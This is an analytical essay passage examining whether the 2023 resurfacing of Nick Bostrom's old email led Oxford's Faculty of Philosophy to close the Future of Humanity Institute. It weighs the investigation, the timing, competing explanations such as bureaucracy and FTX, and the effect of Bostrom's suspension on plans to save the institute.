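When the email became public in January 2023, FHI had been under the freeze for about two years and had only a handful of researchers left. The email could still have changed what happened next. For it to have led directly to the closure, four things would have to be true:

1. Oxford treated the email as a serious matter.
2. The Faculty made the non-renewal decision after the email came out.
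3. The email influenced the people who made that decision.
4. Without the email, they would have renewed the contracts.

Someone who thinks the email was only a contributing factor need only claim that, without it, the Faculty would have waited longer or FHI would have had a better chance of avoiding closure. There is good public evidence that Oxford took the email seriously and fairly good evidence about the timing, but very little about why the Faculty decided to close FHI or what it would have done without the email.

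### The investigation

Within days of the apology, an Oxford spokesperson told The Daily Beast that neither the content nor the language of Bostrom's message fitted the university's commitment to diversity and equality. The university then suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. According to Ough, it also barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing anything connected with FHI until the investigation ended.

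Nobody has published when the suspension began, but it lasted about seven months at most, because Oxford gave its finding on 10 August 2023. Employers often suspend people while they investigate, so the suspension does not show that Oxford expected to find against him. But it was more than a formality, because Oxford barred him from speaking to his own staff for months.

The finding was in his favour. A representative of the university told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and said that his apology was sincere. Bostrom later added extracts from the finding to the foot of his apology, including a passage welcoming the "deep and meaningful reflection" he had begun and his efforts to educate himself. He returned to his official duties.

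Bostrom posted the extracts himself, with an ellipsis in the middle, and Oxford does not seem to have published the rest. The extracts don't mention FHI, his management of it or the damage to its reputation. Although it would be odd for a university to clear a director in August and then close his institute over the same email a few months later, the investigators were judging his character and sincerity. A member of the Faculty's board could have accepted their conclusion and still thought that FHI was more trouble than it was worth. The Faculty also didn't need a finding of wrongdoing to let contracts run out.

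The way Oxford closed FHI is a better argument against a direct link. If Bostrom was the problem, Oxford could have looked for another director, but the Faculty let go of his remaining colleagues too. That looks more like a judgement on the institute than on his 1996 email, although FHI was so closely identified with Bostrom that the Faculty may have seen no point in keeping it without him.

### The timing

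The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that the Faculty "decided" in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. In his final report, Sandberg wrote that the Faculty "announced" it then. This is probably only a difference in wording, but the Faculty could have made the decision before announcing it. The Faculty had reviewed FHI in early 2022, and nobody has published the result. If the review ended with a plan to let the contracts run out, the email came too late to influence it. There is no evidence of such a plan, and the natural reading is still that the Faculty decided in late 2023.

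On that reading, the email came before the decision, but this is weak evidence that it caused the closure. The decision also came after three years of the freeze, the departure of FHI's largest team, the loss of its operations manager and the collapse of FTX. The email is easier to remember than any of these, except perhaps FTX's collapse, but that doesn't make it a more likely cause.

Expiring contracts may also explain why the decision came in late 2023. FHI usually hired researchers for two or three years, and the freeze began in 2020, late in the year by Ough's account. A three-year contract signed just before the freeze would have expired in late 2023, so the Faculty would have had to decide what to do about the last of these contracts around then, whether or not anyone had found the email. This is an inference from the usual contract length, as the actual contract dates are not public.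 Some senior researchers had also been at FHI for well over a decade, and the Faculty occasionally allowed exceptions to the freeze.

### What moved the Faculty

Only two people have made direct public claims about whether the email influenced the decision, and neither was present when it was made. Bostrom's report that the university told him the email played no part is better evidence than Torres's unsourced remark about a last straw. But Bostrom is an interested party, and Oxford's failure to contradict him does little to confirm his account. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a statement it had already issued, so it probably would not have corrected Bostrom even if he had misdescribed the conversation.

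Even an accurate report of the conversation would not establish whether the email affected the decision. The university had accepted Bostrom's apology and could hardly tell him that his colleagues had lost their jobs because of the email, so it had a reason to deny a connection even if there was one. The person who answered him may also not have known what each member of the Faculty was thinking.

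Oxford reportedly told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, which fits the Faculty's earlier shortage of administrators. But that shortage mattered most when FHI had about 40 staff and large new grants. By late 2023, FHI had a few researchers and was mostly unable to hire or raise money, so there was much less to manage.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. This makes it harder to believe that FHI closed simply because the Faculty lacked capacity. Ough assumes that the lab was meant to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. If he is right, the Faculty had room for an institute of this kind but not for FHI. However, the lab may have come with its own administrators and budget, in which case the Faculty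 could still have lacked the capacity to run FHI. And if the Faculty wanted a fresh start without Bostrom, the reason could have been his email, his management or both.

In his blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg said he thought FHI closed because it did not fit Oxford's administrative culture. He compared the university to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole, and had to either expose itself to predators or upset the neighbours by making the hole bigger. Sandberg had posted Bostrom's apology on Twitter himself, so he knew about the scandal when he gave this explanation. But he was a loyal colleague who had seen the conflict from one side.

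An academic "with links to" the Faculty told Ough that paperwork had killed FHI. This is about the closest thing to an account from the Faculty's side, but it is anonymous and second-hand. One participant in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, passed on gossip that the trouble came largely from FHI's expansion, because the university disliked how many junior people were hired for the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme. Another participant replied that this was misleading, or at best a small part of the explanation.

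These explanations can all be partly true, because board members can support the same decision for different reasons. One philosopher might have been disgusted by the email, while another was tired of the paperwork. Minutes might show which concerns came up, but Oxford has not published any, and there seems to be no public freedom-of-information release about the closure.

### If the email had stayed buried

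To survive, FHI would have needed the Faculty to change course. It had been shrinking since 2020, and its seminars were tailing off before the scandal. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that by then FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death". Tanya Singh, the former operations manager, called it "death by a thousand paper cuts". A participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote in April 2024 that they had known about the "slow smothering" for perhaps a year or two, so they may have learned of it before or after the scandal. All three were speaking with hindsight.

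Ord's remark that FHI's closure was "overdetermined" is consistent with this account, and he knew the institute's position far better than most people who have written about it. But he was giving a eulogy in a pub, where listeners would not expect him to list each cause that was sufficient to close the institute.

Bostrom told Ough that the closure came as a relief, because he had "imagined the faculty would, as it were, let us bleed out". He had expected FHI to dwindle as people left, without formally closing. So even its director seems not to have been counting on a recovery.

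His remark leaves open the possibility that the email affected when FHI closed. The Faculty could have let FHI shrink for several more years, but something led it to act sooner. If that was the email, it would help explain why FHI closed in April 2024 rather than, say, 2026, but not why FHI was in decline. The expiry of the contracts could explain the date just as well, as could the Faculty deciding that such a small institute was no longer worth keeping open.

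There is some evidence that FHI could have recovered. The Faculty had granted exceptions to the freeze, and senior staff thought it was worth negotiating to the end. But nobody has reported any sign that in late 2022 the Faculty was about to lift the freeze or wanted to keep the remaining researchers. The claim that it would have renewed their contracts without the email is therefore the weakest part of the argument that the email affected the decision to close.

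### FTX and the Global Priorities Institute

FTX collapsed in November 2022 (Ough puts it in October), two months before the email came out. Ough writes that Bankman-Fried's deceit damaged the reputation of FHI along with the rest of effective altruism. He adds that one can imagine the disgruntlement in the Ryle room at the Faculty, but he does not report that anyone in the Faculty complained.

The evidence that Oxford cared about the email is much stronger than the evidence that it cared about FTX. The Faculty publicly condemned the email, and the university suspended Bostrom. There is no comparable public sign that either acted against FHI over FTX. If concern about reputation influenced the decision on contracts, that concern more likely came from the email, though people who already disliked the institute may have seen the two scandals as one.

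FTX's collapse could have hurt FHI in a more practical way, by making it harder to leave Oxford. In the summer of 2022, an institute thinking of leaving could hope for some of Bankman-Fried's money, but by the end of the year it no longer could. FHI still had a rich supporter in Open Philanthropy, so this would not have made independence impossible.

The Global Priorities Institute is a rough test of how much FTX mattered. If the Faculty had wanted to distance itself from effective altruism, the cause Bankman-Fried favoured, the institute would have been an obvious target because it employed Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. But it stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed.

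The Faculty had been treating the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute differently for two years before Bostrom's email came out. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether the Global Priorities Institute survived because its director had not written a racist email.

The Global Priorities Institute has since closed too, at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page doesn't give a reason, and there seems to be none on record elsewhere. If the institute closed because of another fight over administration, that would strengthen the case that institutes like these struggled in the Faculty with or without a scandal, but if the money ran out or the staff wanted to leave, the closure would have no bearing on FHI. Until someone explains it, the closure mainly undermines Ough's example of an institute that had learned to cope with the Faculty's bureaucracy.

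### The suspension and the search for a way out

The email could have contributed to FHI's closure even if nobody in the Faculty held it against the institute. It led to Bostrom's suspension, which left FHI without its director when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

Staff wanted the university to tell them where they stood. According to Ough, the university refused to speak to them, saying FHI's future was a matter for the director, Bostrom, but it had forbidden him to do anything related to FHI. He could not discuss the problem with his staff privately either. A former member of FHI told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests that he obeyed the ban.

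This went on for much of 2023, and by the end of the year the Faculty had decided against renewing the contracts. So the suspension may have used up most of the time in which FHI could have found a way to stay open. This argument requires only that the email led to the suspension, which is hardly in doubt, and that the suspension ruined a real chance of saving FHI. It does not rely on Torres's source or a secret motive.

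Whether there was such a chance depends on the plans. Ough describes four that senior staff considered during the institute's later years:

- **A chief executive:** Bostrom would keep control of the research and hand over management. This would have dealt with the complaint in Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter that he was a bad delegator, but FHI would have stayed under the Faculty.
- **A college:** FHI would become part of one of Oxford's colleges, which largely govern themselves. It would have stayed in the university with a different host.
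- **Independence:** FHI would leave Oxford altogether, as its AI governance team had done in 2021. Staff valued the connection with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up.
- **Physics:** FHI would transfer to the Faculty of Physics. This plan got as far as discussions between the two sides.

Without dates for the plans, we can't tell which were still being considered in January 2023. Independence seems to have failed mainly because staff did not want it, a reason unrelated to the suspension. The plans for a new chief executive or a college would have required people in Oxford to trust FHI, and having a director under investigation for racism can't have helped.

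FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the institute's failed transfer to Physics. Ough reports this only as a suspicion and gives no evidence for it. If it is true, it is hard to reconcile with the reason Oxford gave Bostrom, because a faculty that lacked the capacity to manage an institute should have been glad to see another department take it. Blocking the move would suggest that some philosophers wanted FHI closed, not just moved to another department. They could have wanted that because of the email, but they had plenty of older grievances.

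Some of Oxford's physicists evidently don't mind working with Bostrom now. *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, an Oxford discussion programme directed by the physicist Shivaji Sondhi, hosted him on 13 May 2026 for a talk on life and purpose after superintelligence. Its website lists him and Ord as senior affiliates and Sandberg as research lead, so three of FHI's central figures are again attached to an Oxford programme. This is evidence against the idea that the email made everyone at Oxford unwilling to work with him. It is much weaker evidence about 2023, when the scandal was fresh and the physicists would have been taking on a whole institute instead of a speaker.

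The indirect argument is weaker because Bostrom had spent little time on relations with the Faculty even when he was free to do so. Cotton-Barratt thought that FHI had suffered for it. Losing him for seven months presumably did less harm than losing a skilled negotiator would have. But the university apparently insisted on dealing with the director, so FHI was still better off with him than with no negotiator.

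Communication did not improve much after Bostrom returned. Hammond described the long wait for news as a "weird limbo". In March 2024, a university IT worker came to his desk, told him that FHI was closing and said he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't even surprised to hear it from "the IT guy". Oxford could have talked to FHI's staff at any point after the investigation ended in August 2023, but it still left at least one of them to find out this way, so the suspension cannot have been the only reason they were getting no answers.
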